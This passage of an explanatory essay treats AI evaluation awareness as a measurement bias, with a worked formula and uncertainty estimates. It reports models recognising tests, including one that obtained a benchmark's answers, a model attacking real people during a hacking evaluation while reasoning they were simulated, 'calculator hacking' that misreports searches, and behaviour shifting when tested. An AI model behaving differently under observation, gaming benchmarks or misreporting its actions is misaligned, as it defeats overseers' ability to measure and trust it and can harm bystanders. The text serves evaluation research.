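Evidence that a model recognised a test and used that to its advantage is rarer. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the clearest case, in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark in some runs and obtained its answers. The advantage was a correct answer, so the case does not show that the model would hide a dangerous tendency.

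A model can also change its behaviour to please researchers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes steering a small open model, GPT-OSS-20b, with patterns related to flattery and, separately, patterns related to scheming. Both raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts, so high awareness does not show which motive, if either, is affecting the model's behaviour.

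Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model could reason that its targets are simulated while causing real harm. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

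### A bias that more questions cannot remove

Suppose M takes an interaction for a test with probability a_T during testing and a_D in real use. It fails at a rate f₁ when it believes it is in a test and f₀ when it does not. If the tasks are otherwise the same, the measured failure rate differs from the rate in use by

bias = (a_T − a_D) × (f₁ − f₀).

Suppose M treats its input as a test 90% of the time during testing and 5% of the time in use, and fails 2% of the time when it does so and 10% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% in testing and 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6% in use. The test's bias is (0.9 − 0.05) × (2 − 10) = −6.8 percentage points.

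The usual 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 3.8% with 1,000 trials and from 2.7% to 2.9% with 100,000. Random errors average out as the number of trials grows, but the error from a model behaving differently when tested has the same sign and size every time. The larger test therefore only makes readers more confident of a wrong value.

The formula also applies to peralice's result. A line of text can change the probability that the model suspects a test by at most 1, so if the line worked only through Fable 5.2's belief that it was in a test, the 27-point drop means that f₁ and f₀ differ by at least 27 points on that task.

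### What an uncertainty statement could include

The GUM tells laboratories to correct a result for any significant systematic effect they recognise and to include the uncertainty of the correction. To make this correction for M, the tester would need to know how often M identifies real use as a possible test and how it behaves when it does not. These are the hardest quantities to observe in a laboratory.

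A tester with only a rough range could use a Type B evaluation. Suppose experiments suggest that M's failure rate is between 0 and 8 points higher in use than in the test. The tester adds 4 points to the measured rate and assigns a standard uncertainty of 4 / √3 = 2.3 points. With 1,000 trials, the result is 6.8% ± 4.7%, which includes the true rate of 9.6%. Running 100,000 trials would reduce the ± 4.7% only to ± 4.6%.

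The range has to be based on evidence, though, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it may need to extend in both directions. If the tester thinks the rate in use could be up to 8 points higher or lower, the tester has no correction to make, and the expanded uncertainty exceeds 9 points, more than three times the measured rate.

A tester without evidence for any range can honestly either report the score as a result under test conditions, along with how often the model recognised the test, or withhold the score. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 had said it was aware of being tested in all three, and Anthropic did not trust that its behaviour there showed what it would do in a real emergency.

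### Reducing the bias

The bias is zero if M is as likely to suspect a test during real use as during testing, or if suspicion does not change its behaviour. Testers can work on the first condition and developers on the second. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as cheema quotes it, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Training might achieve this, but a certifier would still need experiments to confirm it.

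#### More realistic tests

Testers can try to remove the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents, whose commands need believable replies even though the test cannot touch the real files and networks. They had another model simulate the replies, then had a judge model pick the real transcript from pairs containing one real and one simulated transcript. At first, the judge chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original code, past replies and other context, this rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

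A more capable model may detect what that judge missed, so this result needs rechecking with each new checkpoint. Extreme scenarios are also harder to disguise as real use, because opportunities to commit blackmail rarely come up in ordinary work.

#### Tests drawn from real use

For ordinary chat, Williams and colleagues used real conversations with an earlier model instead of writing test questions. They removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones.

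They used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then checked the forecasts against real use. Most forecasts for this and two earlier models were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, though, the method was no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It did better than that assumption where rates had changed a lot.

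Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software. A test can therefore give badly wrong results even when the model doesn't recognize it as a test.

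Outside testers usually don't have a developer's private conversations. The average forecast using WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data.

#### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, and it may detect that the model recognises a test even when the model does not say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that what a model represents internally, what it says and what changes its behaviour are related but distinct. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour were modest. A probe can therefore help a tester with access to the weights estimate a_T, but the tester still needs f₁ − f₀ to calculate the bias.

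#### Comparing the test with real use

The closest equivalent to driving the car with portable instruments is to measure the same behaviour in tests and after release. The difference between the two results includes the bias, even if no one knows whether the model believed it was being tested. OpenAI has begun to track this difference, according to Hsu and Arnesen. The tasks need to be similar in both settings, because harder tasks in one would also produce a difference. The comparison also can't measure failures too rare to appear in the sample.

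It also comes too late for M's certificate, which is needed before release. The gap measured on an earlier checkpoint may be a poor substitute. On peralice's task, the added line lowered cheating by 4 points for Fable 5.1 and by 27 points for Fable 5.2, so a correction based on the older model would have missed most of the effect in the newer one.
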